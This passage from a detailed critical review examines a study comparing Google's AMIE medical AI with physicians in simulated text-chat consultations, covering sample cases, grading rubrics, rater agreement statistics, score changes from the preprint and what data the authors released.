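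When Oluwassen complained that the pain was getting worse, the physician replied with one sentence about the test results. The next message listed four possible drugs without choosing one, and the physician's form for that visit didn't name any of them. Oluwassen also asked about tests and how long she would have to wait to see the specialist, but the physician answered only the question about tests. The physician seems to have copied part of that answer from a guideline, because it uses the British abbreviation for a blood count and the physician used the North American one elsewhere. The answer did include checks for hepatitis and tuberculosis before treatment, which AMIE's plan lacked.

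In the script for the third visit, Oluwassen was taking methotrexate, a low dose of the steroid prednisone, and ibuprofen. The physician asked what she was taking and learned about all three. AMIE asked only about side effects from methotrexate, so it didn't discover that she was still taking the ibuprofen it had told her to stop in its plan.

Both left her methotrexate dose unchanged. The physician arranged to see her again in four weeks. AMIE chose three months, even though her pain was still six out of ten and its previous plan had allowed for raising the dose every week or two. What AMIE told her about the future was much kinder, and explained how treatment could protect her joints. The physician answered her question about complications with a list that included disability, heart disease, lung disease and "increased mortality".

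The grades separate the quality of the conversation from the quality of the plan:

| Grade | AMIE, visits 1, 2 and 3 | Physician, visits 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | Favourable at all three | Favourable at all three |
| Free of clinically significant error | Yes at all three | Yes at all three |
| Appropriate treatment recommended | Yes, no, yes | No at all three |
| Treatment precise enough | Yes at all three | No at all three |
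| Empathy, according to specialists | Favourable, favourable, very favourable | Very unfavourable, neutral, neutral |
| Actor happy to return | Yes at all three | No, no, yes |

AMIE's clearest advantages were in the precision of its treatment and in how it talked to the patient. The low marks for the physician's treatment plans seem deserved, at least at the second visit, where the form listed no drug. However, AMIE and the physician received the same grade every time for the overall appropriateness of the plan.

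After the first visit, both AMIE and the physician answered that Oluwassen did not need a video call or an in-person visit. The specialists marked that recommendation as appropriate for AMIE but inappropriate for the physician, and the reason is unclear. The physician had added that a physical examination would be useful once the results were in, which may have made the answer look inconsistent. A poor impression of the conversation may also have affected the grade.

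### Whether the physicians were a fair comparison

The first referee, a physician, called the doctor's behaviour in this case "highly questionable". The referee thought the doctor had jumped to a conclusion without asking proper questions, and other physicians who saw the example agreed that it raised concerns about the baseline. Matching or beating the doctors in a study is less of an achievement if they perform worse than doctors usually do.

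The commentary on the case describes the physician as more direct and less explanatory than AMIE, and says this could perhaps seem abrupt because of the unfamiliar text chat. The format may account for the short messages, but it doesn't explain why the physician skipped basic questions about the joints, which take a few seconds to type.

The second released case further weakens the excuse, because its physician used the same chat window and was friendly and thorough. The fictional patient, John Miller, is 32 and has diarrhoea, bloating and weight loss caused by coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten (a protein in wheat, barley and rye) that damages the small intestine. The physician asked about his bowels, pain, diet, travel, family and medicines before suggesting any tests. The first referee thought this doctor was "much more in line with physician behavior".

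This physician also handled the most important decision better than AMIE did. After blood tests pointed to coeliac disease, John needed a biopsy, in which a small sample of intestine is checked for damage. That damage can heal once a patient stops eating gluten, so stopping too early may give a falsely reassuring result. The physician told John to keep eating a little gluten every day until the biopsy and explained why.

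AMIE advised the opposite. At the first visit, it told John to cut down on bread, pasta and cereals while he waited for his blood tests. In its form for that visit, AMIE contradicted itself by recommending less gluten in one item and advising him in another to keep eating it for at least six weeks before testing. At the second visit, it ordered the biopsy and told him to continue a gluten-free diet in the meantime, though it also told him that the damage can heal on such a diet.

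The specialists gave the two plans identical grades at both visits. They rated each plan very favourably overall and judged it free of clinically significant error. The authors' commentary on the case criticises AMIE for ordering an unnecessary stool test but doesn't mention the diet.

The fixed script also hid the consequences of the doctor's advice. John's biopsy shows coeliac disease regardless of that advice, so AMIE's mistake had no effect on the third visit. In the physician's version, the actor said he had started the gluten-free diet "like we talked about last time", although the physician had told him to wait. The physician showed better judgement than AMIE in this case, but neither the plan grades nor the patient's outcome reflected it.

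Readers can't tell from these two cases how many of the 21 physicians resembled the one in the first case. The authors didn't pick the cases at random, and both come from the Canadian half of the study. The first referee asked the authors to release all the scenarios with their grades. Readers can now look for AMIE's mistakes in every scenario, but they can see a physician's responses only in these two, so they must largely take the physicians' standard on trust.

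A single weak physician could not explain the main results. With about five patients each, one doctor could lower the group's score by only around five percentage points, and the widest gaps between AMIE and the physicians were several times that size. Several weak physicians, however, could have had a substantial effect. The article gives scores only for the physicians as a group, and an anonymized breakdown by individual would help settle the matter. If most of the 21 scored close to the average, the referee's concern would be much weaker.

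### Canadian and Indian doctors, British guidelines

The third referee objected that the study graded physicians from Canada and India partly on whether they followed British guidelines, and that they might have done better against the guidelines they normally use. The study also gave the simulated patients Oluwassen and John home addresses in England.

Liévin and colleagues reply in the article that doctors in other countries also use or adapt NICE and BMJ guidance. They add that all the participants had the documents and could consult them after each chat without a time limit. They concede that this did not fully match clinical practice, where doctors rely on experience and quick reference tools and can depart from guidelines.

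Access to the documents reasonably answers part of the objection. The specialists judged that the physicians chose suitable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, so finding the right document wasn't the main problem. But a doctor who has treated a disease one way for ten years may pick the right British guideline from the list and still write down the usual Canadian or Indian treatment.

How much this matters depends on the disease. On the form for Oluwassen's first visit, her physician cited the Canadian guidelines for rheumatoid arthritis and added, "All are similar." If that is right, the choice of country made little difference in her case. It would matter more where national guidelines differ on which drug to use first or when to refer a patient. The effect should be strongest in the grades for following guidelines and weaker in the grades for serious errors, since a sound plan is unlikely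 to be dangerous just because it follows Canadian guidelines instead of British ones. Specialists could test this by grading the same plans again against Canadian and Indian guidelines. The study leaves the use of local guidelines to future work.

### Other advantages on each side

Text chat suited AMIE because its developers had trained it on written conversations, whereas a family doctor is used to hearing a patient's voice, seeing how the patient moves and examining a sore joint.

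The form favoured AMIE as well. The physicians had to type every test, drug and dose as free text, and they could lose marks for precision if they answered briefly. In many clinics, doctors order through software with preset doses and standard groups of tests, and a pharmacist may check the result. The authors suggest that such software would probably improve AMIE's performance. It might well help the physicians more, because AMIE already wrote out doses in full, while omitting them was one of the physicians' main weaknesses. Writing at length also takes AMIE very little time, while a physician filling in a fifteenth form has good reason to be brief.

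The physicians had advantages they would not have on a normal working day. They saw only a few patients, had complete transcripts of every earlier visit, and could look things up for as long as they wished. The cases were also easier to follow than real ones, because there were no long medical records to search and what happened between visits mostly concerned the patient's main complaint.

These advantages affect different grades, so they don't cancel out. The transcripts and unlimited reading time should have helped the physicians remember the case and choose a sound treatment, so a low mark for an unsuitable treatment is fairly good evidence against a physician's plan. A low mark for leaving out a dose is weaker evidence, since the physician might have selected the correct dose from a menu in the clinic. Having AMIE and the physicians place orders through ordinary clinic software would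 show how much of AMIE's lead in precision comes from better decisions rather than from writing out more detail.

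## How the plans and conversations were graded

Thirty specialist physicians graded the plans and conversations, and the 21 patient actors graded their own conversations. The study's scores for AMIE and the physicians it was compared with summarize the graders' opinions, since nobody can measure the quality of a plan directly.

### The specialists and what they read

Liévin and colleagues divided the specialists into ten panels of three, one for each of the five specialty groups in each region, India and North America. Each panel graded the ten scenarios from its own group and region. Indian cardiologists, for example, graded the heart cases that involved Indian actors and physicians.

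The first referee complained in the *Peer Review File* that the manuscript had very little information about the raters' experience, and the authors added a list. The specialists had between one and 29 years of practice after residency. The median was seven years overall, 12 in North America and five in India. The three who graded the Indian cases in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology had one, three and three years. The rater with one year had less experience than any of the 21 physicians in the study.

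Some specialists graded diseases outside their own field. Neurologists were the only specialists listed for the group that covers nerves, muscles and joints. Under the researchers' matching rule, they graded the plans for Oluwassen, the fictional accountant with rheumatoid arthritis, although rheumatologists normally treat that disease. Specialists in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology graded the plans for chronic kidney disease. A neurologist who never prescribes methotrexate probably has to rely more on the guideline and on how convincing the plan looks. But joint and kidney diseases account for only eight of the 100 scenarios, so this can't have changed the results much.

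After training on the 20 practice scenarios, the specialists also had detailed instructions in the form, with pop-up notes on particular questions.

For each scenario, a specialist received the transcripts and post-questionnaires from all three visits at once, then graded each visit separately. This let the specialist judge whether a plan had developed sensibly over time. But a specialist grading Oluwassen's first visit could already know that her blood tests would confirm rheumatoid arthritis. That knowledge may make a doctor who suspected the disease from the start look wiser than the evidence at the time justified, or make sensible checks for other causes look wasteful. This applied to both AMIE and the physicians, so it probably affected the individual grades more than the comparison between them.

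Every specialist on a panel graded both AMIE and the physician for each scenario, in random order. The authors pointed to this when the first referee said it was hard to tell "slightly" from "somewhat" on the rating scales. They agreed that people use such words differently, but argued that a strict specialist would be strict with both plans. However, grading both may make a brief plan look worse next to a long one than it would alone.

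The work was also repetitive. Each specialist graded 60 visits, because ten scenarios of three visits each were played once with AMIE and once with a physician. The supplement lists 46 measures for the specialists, so each of them gave roughly 2,700 grades. With so many grades to give, a specialist's general impression of a visit could easily influence the grades on individual measures.

### Fifteen measures of a plan

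The study's main results on plan quality use 15 of the 46 measures. Nine are yes-or-no questions, and six use four- or five-point scales.

| Part of the plan | Yes-or-no questions | Measures on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Is it free of significant error? Is the follow-up appropriate? Does it avoid conflict with guidelines, or justify the conflict? | Overall appropriateness; choice of applicable guidelines |
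| Investigations | Does it include appropriate ones? Does it avoid inappropriate ones? Are they precise enough? | Alignment with guidelines; references to guidelines |
| Treatments | Does it include appropriate ones? Does it avoid inappropriate ones? Are they precise enough? | Alignment with guidelines; references to guidelines |

The questions about appropriate and inappropriate items cover different mistakes. For the woman of 58 with a blood pressure of 152 over 94, a doctor who forgets to check her kidneys has left out an appropriate investigation, while one who orders a brain scan for no reason has added an inappropriate one. A plan to "start a blood pressure tablet" may be the right treatment but still fail on precision because it doesn't name the drug or dose.

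The measures overlap a good deal. If a physician writes only "medication", a specialist can't tell whether the drug is suitable or whether it agrees with the guideline, so one short answer may lose marks on several measures. Fifteen favourable results for AMIE would therefore be much weaker evidence than 15 from independent tests.

Six of the 15 measures concern guidelines, and two of those six concern references to them. AMIE had a built-in advantage on those two because its output format has a place for citations beside each item in its plan. A physician who gave the same correct treatment without citing anything could score lower on them.

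Besides these 15 measures, the specialists graded the list of possible diagnoses and the decision on whether the patient needed a video call or an in-person visit. They also recorded whether AMIE or the physician remembered important information from earlier visits, and whether either had confabulated (stated invented facts).

### Grades for the conversation

After each visit, the actors filled in the General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire, named after the body that regulates British doctors. It covers, for example, whether the doctor was polite and put the patient at ease. The actors also answered some questions from the rubric of PACES, the British clinical examination, about how well the doctor drew out information and dealt with the patient's concerns.

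The specialists used the full PACES rubric, for which the supplement lists 16 measures. Five cover how well the doctor asked about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, family history and medicines. Another five cover the accuracy, clarity, structure, completeness and professionalism of the doctor's explanations. The rest include empathy, clinical judgement and the patient's welfare.

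The actors' grades are good evidence of how polite and clear the conversations were, but little evidence of whether the medicine was right. The actors were best placed to judge whether a conversation felt rushed or kind, but they weren't in a position to notice a wrong dose. They also weren't ill, so a reassuring answer wouldn't harm them if it turned out to be wrong.

### MXEKF, the new rubric

In their earlier study of diagnosis, Tu and colleagues also used a rubric on patient-centred communication. Liévin and colleagues replaced it with a new one, the Management Reasoning Empirical Key Features (MXEKF). Research by Cook and others had identified 12 features of how clinicians manage patients, and the new rubric is based on ten of them.

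Five of the ten mostly concern the decision itself:

- comparing several defensible options and choosing among them
- knowing the particular illness
- forecasting how it will go
- monitoring the patient and adjusting the plan
- handling the interplay of people, settings and competing priorities

Four of the features concern the patient: giving weight to the patient's preferences, constraints and values; sharing decisions; building a relationship; and acting as the patient's "teacher and salesperson", which means explaining the plan and persuading the patient to follow it. The last feature is how well the doctor organises the visit.

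The specialists graded all ten on a five-point scale from poor to excellent. The actors graded seven, leaving out the choice among options, knowledge of the illness and the forecast.

One of the two features the researchers dropped was knowledge of how the local health system works, which they considered too specific to particular places. That is reasonable for a simulated clinic, but it removed something a local family doctor is likely to be good at, such as knowing which hospital can do a scan this week. The other was "management scripts", the mental templates clinicians use to organise what they know about treating a condition. The researchers had no practical way to collect these from the physicians.

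Reasoning is hard to see in a transcript, so the specialists also needed the written answers on the post-questionnaire. A physician may have weighed two drugs carefully but typed only the name of the chosen one, leaving a specialist little reasoning to credit.

The first referee called it "concerning" that nobody outside the study had validated MXEKF. Researchers could validate it by checking whether experienced doctors score higher than students, or whether patients do better under doctors with high scores. The authors agreed that the rubric lacks external validation and describe it as a pilot. They hoped that their figures on agreement between raters would help readers judge its value. Those figures can show that specialists use the rubric in similar ways, but not that their grades reflect the quality of care.

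The two cases with published grades give limited and mixed evidence of how reliable the specialists' judgement was overall. The authors point out that the physician the referee criticised received lower grades than the one the referee found normal. But the specialists' grades did not reflect AMIE's mistake about John's gluten-free diet.

### From three ratings to a percentage

For each measure on a scale, the researchers took the median (middle) of the three specialists' ratings. For yes-or-no questions, they took the majority answer. They counted the top two options on each scale as favourable and the rest as unfavourable. A score of 80% for the physicians at the first visit means 80 of their 100 plans were counted as favourable.

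Suppose three specialists rate two plans for the same invented patient from 1 to 5, with 5 as the best:

| Plan | First specialist | Second specialist | Third specialist | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE's | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Favourable |
| Physician's | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Unfavourable |

The average ratings are close, at 3.7 and 3.3, and the third specialist preferred the physician's plan. In the percentages, though, AMIE's plan counts as favourable and the physician's does not. The method can also hide a difference. If AMIE's plan had received three 4s and the physician's three 5s, both would count equally as favourable.

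The majority rule matters most for serious errors. If two specialists find a plan free of significant error and the third thinks it could harm the patient, the plan counts as free of significant error. The rule sensibly prevents one eccentric rater from deciding the result, but it may also hide a real error, such as a wrong dose, that only one specialist noticed. Counting the plans to which at least one specialist objected would be more useful for judging safety.

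For MXEKF, the researchers instead compared the two medians directly and recorded a preference for the higher one, or a tie if they were equal. For the actors, they compared the single rating that the actor had given each side. In the invented case above, AMIE would win by one point, which would count the same as winning by three.

### One specialist becomes three

In the preprint by Palepu and colleagues, ten specialists did the rating, with one specialist per case. The first referee asked about agreement between raters, which can't be measured with only one rater per case. Palepu and colleagues then recruited more specialists and recalculated all the scores.

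The change filled many gaps in the data. The researchers excluded a scenario from a comparison if the grade for either side was "not applicable". In the preprint, two of the comparisons on precision therefore included only 72 of the 100 scenarios. With three ratings per case, no comparison lost more than two scenarios.

It also changed the percentages in a way that is easy to misread. AMIE's score for overall appropriateness at the first visit rose from 88% to 95%, but this doesn't have to mean that the new specialists thought better of AMIE. A median of three falls in the top two options only when at least two of the specialists chose one of those options, so it works like a majority vote. If each specialist approves of 88% of the plans, and their disapprovals fall on different plans at random, then at least two of the three will approve of about 96%:

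0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 ≈ 0.96

The vote alone could therefore explain the whole rise. By the same calculation, the physicians' score would have risen from 74% to about 83%, but it fell to 72%. Either the specialists largely agreed on which of the physicians' plans were poor, or the new specialists graded the physicians more harshly than the first ones did. In both cases, the physicians' low score did not come from one harsh rater per panel.

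### How far the specialists agreed

Liévin and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Randolph's kappa. It starts from the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer, and then subtracts the agreement one would expect if they had answered at random, with every answer equally likely. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. With *P* as the observed share of agreement, the formula for two possible answers is:

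kappa = (*P* − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2*P* − 1

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than coin tosses would, and 1 means that they always agree. For the overall appropriateness of the plan, the researchers report 0.92, so pairs of specialists gave the same answer 96% of the time on average. When three people choose between two answers, they either all agree or split two to one. Only one of the three pairs agrees in a split, so an average of 96% means that the panel was unanimous in about 94% of cases.

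The researchers calculated kappa for each panel and averaged the results. The average was above 0.8, which they call "almost perfect" agreement, on 41 of the 46 measures. The lowest average, for the overall measure of guideline use, was 0.67, which implies that the panel was split in about a quarter of cases.

These figures support the grades less strongly than they appear to, because they measure agreement on whether AMIE did at least as well as the physician, not on whether a plan was appropriate. Before measuring agreement, the researchers reduced each specialist's two ratings to a yes or no answer to that question, counting ties as yes. Suppose one specialist gives both plans a 5, another gives both a 3, and the last gives both a 1. They disagree sharply about how appropriate the plans are, but the analysis records full agreement because all three rated AMIE at least as high as the physician.

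The authors chose this answer because it matches the study's main question, which was a comparison. It reasonably supports the claim that AMIE's plans were seldom worse. It doesn't support the absolute percentages, such as the 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans that the specialists found appropriate, because nobody has published how often the specialists agreed on whether a plan was appropriate.

Kappa also rises when nearly all the answers are the same. Imagine specialists who each decide that AMIE did at least as well in 98% of cases, and who pick the other 2% by drawing lots. Two of them will agree whenever both say yes or both say no:

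0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

That gives a kappa of 0.92, the same as in the study, even though these specialists don't agree on which of AMIE's plans were worse. The 98% is plausible because, after the ratings were converted to favourable and unfavourable, the physician's plan came out ahead on overall appropriateness in only six of 300 comparisons. The 0.92 therefore shows that the specialists rarely rated AMIE below the physician, but not that they agreed on which plans were weak.

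The researchers chose Randolph's kappa over Krippendorff's alpha, a common alternative, because so few of the answers were negative. Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs, so it can be very low when one answer is rare, even if the raters almost always agree. Neither measure is easy to interpret here. Counts of unanimous and split panels, given separately for AMIE's plans and the physicians' plans, would have been clearer.

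A few of the kappa values are surprisingly high. For whether the plan included appropriate investigations, kappa is 1.00 after rounding. By majority vote, the physicians did better on this measure in 12 of 300 comparisons. If each specialist had picked that many at random, kappa would have been only about 0.85. To reach 1.00, the specialists must have agreed in almost every comparison. That is remarkable for independent judgements, and the supplement doesn't include the counts needed to check it.

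### What the authors released

The first referee's main objection to the original manuscript was the "complete inability to independently validate these claims". The referee thought the best remedy was to share the model, and the next best was to release AMIE's and the physicians' conversations with the grades. Medical privacy was no obstacle because the patients were fictional. *Nature*'s editor also asked for both sets of transcripts, and for as much of the training data, code and model weights as possible. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

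The authors first responded with basic information on all 120 scenarios and two complete cases, and later added the grades for those two cases. The first referee still would not recommend using such a tool without more transparency, and Wu urged the authors to publish every scenario in the same format as the two complete cases. The authors then agreed to the wider release, but only for AMIE's side.

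| Material | Public? |
|---|---|
| Scenarios, including the actors' information | All 120 |
| AMIE's conversations and forms | All 120 scenarios |
| Physicians' conversations and forms | Two scenarios |
| Grades from specialists and actors, case by case | Two scenarios |
| Prompts | Yes |
| Training data | Only the parts that were already open |
| Model weights | No |

The researchers said they could not share the weights or the remaining training data because of their commercial nature. Companies commonly take this position, and it prevents outsiders from running the tested version of AMIE on new patients.

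The release still allows much independent work on AMIE's side. Other specialists can regrade its 300 plans from the main study and count every error that any one of them notices. Rheumatologists could grade the arthritis plans. Researchers can also give the same scenarios to newer models. The authors said licensing restrictions had prevented them from making this comparison with competitors' models before the release.

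Nobody outside the study can do the same for the physicians. If new specialists gave AMIE's plans a lower score than the original specialists did, outside researchers couldn't tell whether AMIE's lead had shrunk or the new specialists were stricter with everyone. To find out, the researchers would have to recruit new physicians to see the same simulated patients, then mix their plans with AMIE's so that the graders couldn't tell which were which. This would be expensive, but it would answer the referee's doubts about whether the original physicians were typical.

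Releasing the specialists' individual ratings for all 100 scenarios would have few drawbacks by comparison. An anonymized spreadsheet would show how often only one of the three specialists saw a serious error, without revealing anything about how Google trained AMIE.

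## Appropriate, precise and aligned with guidelines: the scores

Specialists rated AMIE's plans higher than the physicians' on most measures of quality. The gap was widest on whether a treatment was specific enough to carry out. Most of the measures assess whether a recommendation is appropriate (suits the patient), precise (has enough detail to act on) or aligned (agrees with the clinical guideline). A plan can have one of these qualities and lack the others.

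### One patient, several plans

Suppose a week of home readings confirms that the 58-year-old woman has high blood pressure, and the guideline recommends starting with the drug amlodipine. A doctor who writes "amlodipine, 5 mg once a day, review in four weeks" meets all three standards. "Start medication and review" would be the right idea, but too vague for a pharmacist to dispense anything.

Suppose she stopped taking amlodipine years ago because it made her ankles swell badly. The detailed prescription is just as precise and still matches the guideline's first recommendation, but it is wrong for her. A doctor who chooses a different drug has a good reason to depart from that recommendation.

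Palepu and colleagues published the questions that the specialists answered. The form's example of a precise treatment gave a drug's name, dose and frequency rather than just its class. Its example of a precise test was "pulse oximetry" (measuring oxygen in the blood with a clip on the finger) rather than "investigate respiratory function". By these examples, a precise prescription requires more detail than a precise test order.

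For alignment, the specialists judged how far a treatment or test was "aligned with, or defensible by reference to, a guideline recommendation". Under this wording, the doctor who avoids amlodipine could still be defensible, at least if the guideline mentions alternatives. The specialists chose from five answers, ranging from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers counted "moderately" as favourable, so a plan could pass without following the guideline closely.

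Appropriateness is the broadest of the three qualities and depends most on the specialist's own judgement.

### The scores in *Nature*

The table gives the percentage of plans that the panels of three specialists rated favourably, with AMIE's score first in each pair.

| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95 v 72 | 96 v 80 | 98 v 81 |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87 v 66 | 90 v 62 | 94 v 71 |
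| Treatments precise enough | 96 v 62 | 95 v 65 | 95 v 67 |
| Investigations precise enough | 98 v 87 | 99 v 82 | 98 v 82 |
| Treatments aligned with guidelines | 91 v 87 (doubtful) | 93 v 75 | 97 v 79 |
| Investigations aligned with guidelines | 91 v 77 | 94 v 76 | 93 v 82 |
| Treatments supported by guideline references | 100 v 92 | 100 v 91 | 100 v 86 |
| Applicable guidelines chosen | 91 v 87 | 92 v 94 | 91 v 92 |

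For treatment alignment at the first visit, Liévin and colleagues report 91% for AMIE and 87% for the physicians, with a P value of 0.014, but one of these figures is probably a misprint. A low P value means that chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. A lead of four plans in 100 can't produce a P value of 0.014, even if AMIE's plan was better in every case where the two grades differed. The previous sentence in the article gives the same two percentages for the choice of guidelines, so someone may have copied them by mistake. Elsewhere in the article, a gap of 11 points has the same P value, so the physicians' true score was probably nearer 80%.

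On several other measures, AMIE clearly led at only some visits. Its plans more often included appropriate investigations at the second visit (94% against 75%) and the third (92% against 79%). They more often avoided inappropriate treatments at the second visit (99% against 91%) and were more often free of significant error at the third (98% against 89%). The article also lists follow-up advice at the second visit as a clear lead for AMIE, but the scores were 100% and 97%, and a difference of three plans is too small to support that.

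The physicians did about as well as AMIE in two areas, one of which was how often they chose applicable guidelines. This was fairly easy for anyone who had the diagnosis right, because guideline titles usually name the disease. Half of the 100 BMJ Best Practice documents in the collection were also directly relevant to one of the study's conditions. For Oluwassen, the accountant with rheumatoid arthritis, AMIE and the physician picked the same three documents at the first visit.

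The physicians also avoided inappropriate investigations about as well as AMIE. At the third visit they scored 90% and AMIE scored 88%, which is lower than any of AMIE's third-visit scores in the table. The specialists therefore judged that 12 of AMIE's 100 plans at that visit included a test the patient shouldn't have had. The researchers had instructed AMIE to "think twice before prescribing a test", but its plans merge four drafts, and merging may add unnecessary tests as well as useful ones. Unnecessary tests cost money and can lead to false alarms, so this is a weakness, although the physicians shared it.

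### What changed after the preprint

Some of the results changed a good deal when the researchers went from one specialist's rating per case to three.

| Measure | Preprint | *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate, visit 1 | 88 v 74 | 95 v 72 |
| Appropriate treatments recommended, visit 2 | 85 v 71 | 90 v 62 |
| Treatments precise enough, visit 1 | 94 v 67 | 96 v 62 |
| Investigations precise enough, visit 1 | 91 v 91 | 98 v 87 |
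| Inappropriate investigations avoided, visit 3 | 83 v 86 | 88 v 90 |
| Applicable guidelines chosen, visit 1 | 92 v 76 | 91 v 87 |

In the preprint, AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness was clear only at the first visit, and its lead in appropriate treatments only at the second. With three ratings per case, both leads were clear at every visit. AMIE also led in the preciseness of first-visit investigations, which had been a tie in the preprint.

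In the choice of guidelines, by contrast, AMIE's clear lead at the first visit shrank between the preprint and the Nature paper. The physicians rose from 76% to 87%, while AMIE slipped from 92% to 91%. The majority vote by itself would raise 76% to about 85% and 92% to about 98%. AMIE fell short of that either because the additional specialists thought less of its choices than the first ones had, or because the specialists agreed on which choices were poor.

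The article has updated results, but parts of its discussion seem unchanged from the preprint. The discussion still describes AMIE as ahead on overall appropriateness and follow-up advice, particularly at the first visit, with a gap that "closed over the subsequent encounters". That was a fair description of the preprint's results. In the final scores, the gap in overall appropriateness narrowed from 23 points to 16 and then 17, but did not close. The article now reports the difference in follow-up advice at the second visit instead of the first.

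The discussion also says that AMIE chose guidelines better than the physicians at the first visit. The earlier scores of 92% against 76% supported that, but the final scores of 91% against 87% don't safely support it, and the article's results section calls the two sides similar. The discussion's sentences on guidelines and on the overall plan are both nearly identical in the preprint. Someone who reads only the discussion would think that the physicians caught up on the overall plan, which they didn't, and that AMIE was better at finding guidelines, which the final scores don't show.

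### Where the physicians lost marks

The physicians scored lowest on treatment. The specialists found that 38 of the physicians' 100 second-visit plans didn't recommend appropriate treatments, but only nine included an inappropriate one. At least 29 plans therefore fell short without recommending anything inappropriate, so the usual problem must have been a treatment that was missing or too vague to credit.

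The specialists seldom judged missing treatments to be significant errors, although leaving out a treatment can harm a patient as much as choosing a bad one. At the third visit, 29 of the physicians' plans lacked appropriate treatments and 11 contained a significant error, so at least 18 plans lacked appropriate treatments but had no significant error. The wording of the form may have contributed. Its examples of a significant error were a wrong dose and an inappropriate drug or treatment, which could have led specialists to look for bad recommendations and pay less attention to missing ones.

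At the third visit, the specialists rated 81 of the physicians' plans as appropriate overall but only 67 as having precise enough treatments, so at least 14 plans were rated appropriate despite imprecise treatments. This is some evidence that the specialists judged the qualities separately, as they did for Oluwassen's physician.

It is unclear how much of AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness came from its extra detail. At the third visit, 19 of the physicians' plans failed on overall appropriateness and 33 on the preciseness of treatment. If all 19 were among the 33, vagueness might account for most of the physicians' deficit. If few of them were, the physicians were making worse decisions. Liévin and colleagues could answer this by tabulating, from their existing grades, how often both faults occurred in the same plan.

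### How much of the detail came from instructions

Liévin and colleagues' supplement includes the detailed prompt for the Mx agent, which writes AMIE's plans. Under that prompt, the agent has to give each drug's name, dosage and purpose, and each test's name, sample type and purpose. It must also state when the patient should come back, as a range such as "in 2-4 weeks". It has to name the blood tests instead of writing "Order blood tests". The specialists' form used almost the same contrast to explain preciseness.

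The researchers had also selected AMIE's design partly for how detailed its plans were. During development, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare AMIE's plans for the 20 practice scenarios with clinicians' reference plans. The model picked a winner on each of nine criteria, including the most detailed investigations, the most detailed treatments and the best alignment with guidelines. The researchers then chose a version of AMIE that did well on all nine.

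Gemini rated the AMIE plans above the clinicians' plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the criterion and the version. The researchers acknowledge that language model judges tend to give higher ratings to long answers and to text from models like themselves. The comparisons could still help them choose between versions of AMIE, since the bias applied to all of them. But AMIE also got higher ratings for writing long plans, before any specialist had seen them.

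The physicians had much less guidance, as far as the article shows. The researchers instructed them, like AMIE, to consult the guideline collection and base their decisions on it where appropriate, but the article doesn't mention telling them to include doses or how much detail to give. The physicians typed their plans into open boxes with headings such as "Recommendations or Actions", which a busy doctor could reasonably read as a request for brief notes.

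Oluwassen's first visit shows how this could lower a score. In the chat, her physician told her to continue with ibuprofen and add paracetamol. On the form for the specialists, according to *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, the same physician wrote only the categories "Analgesics, NSAIDS" and a mention of drugs that suppress the immune system, all dependent on her results. (NSAIDs are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen.) AMIE, by contrast, was instructed in its prompt to leave nothing out, because the patient would see only the plan.

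The specialists may also have been generous to AMIE in this case. AMIE advised Oluwassen to continue with ibuprofen as needed and to limit the dose and duration, but it gave no dose or limit, and instead said she would receive information on recommended dosages. The example on the form includes a name, dose and frequency, so AMIE's item fell short of it, yet the specialists marked the treatment as precise enough. The item was more useful than the physician's because it named the drug and discussed its side effects, but its length and explanation may have made it look more precise than it was.

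The pattern of scores fits the idea that the physicians wrote too little. They scored much higher for precise investigations (82% to 87%) than for precise treatments (62% to 67%), and a precise test order often needs only the test's name. On Oluwassen's form, the physician's list of "CBC", "ESR" and "CRP" was enough for a laboratory, whereas a similar list of drugs would leave out the doses. The physicians may have known more about tests than about drugs, but the extra writing that treatments need is the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

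AMIE's preciseness is still useful. The instructions are part of the system, and a doctor who received one of its plans would benefit from the detail whatever had prompted it. Patients with arthritis, for example, take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. AMIE's plan for Oluwassen specified the weekly schedule. The authors also cite research in which patients prefer precise, clear language, and suggest that such language might lead more of them to complete their tests and follow-up visits.

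However, the scores can't show that AMIE knew more than the physicians about doses. To test this, the researchers could give physicians the same instructions about detail that AMIE received and have specialists grade the new plans. They could also return the vague plans to the physicians who wrote them and ask for the missing doses. If the physicians filled them in correctly, most of AMIE's lead in preciseness would be due to how much detail the physicians wrote down, rather than what they knew.

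The preciseness questions also don't test whether the details are right. A wrong dose is still precise, and it can be more dangerous than a vague recommendation because people can act on it without working out the details. The specialists judged correctness through other questions, on which AMIE scored well, but they missed its mistake about John's gluten-free diet.

### What a perfect score for references means

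AMIE scored 100% at all three visits for supporting its treatments with guideline references. The specialists chose among four answers: the plan had no references, none of its references were appropriate, some were, or all were. The researchers counted both of the last two as favourable, so a plan with one good reference and several irrelevant ones would have passed.

The citation slots in AMIE's output format may have helped it less than one would expect. On the released form for Oluwassen's first visit, AMIE's recommendations have no codes beside them. Instead, AMIE and the physicians both list their chosen guidelines at the top of the form. If the specialists saw the other forms in the same layout, they probably gave credit for that list. That would also explain how physicians who typed short notes by hand could score between 86% and 92%.

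The measure is therefore a weak test of whether guidelines support a plan. It shows that AMIE reliably attached at least one suitable document to its treatments, and that the physicians usually did. To learn whether guidelines support each recommendation, a grader would have to check it against the relevant passage, as the authors did informally for the two released cases.

### What alignment with guidelines is worth

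A low score for alignment could mean that a doctor forgot the guideline, never knew it, or had a good reason to do something else, and only the first two are failures. Experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so a test that rewards alignment could penalise them.

Liévin and colleagues accept much of this. They write that managing patients involves far more than guidelines, which often don't apply to individual practice settings. But they argue that putting guidelines into practice has been associated with better care, and that it can reduce complications and deaths in complex chronic illnesses. They suggest that a system like AMIE could help clinics apply guidelines for heart failure and diabetes, or help researchers study unjustified differences in treatment.

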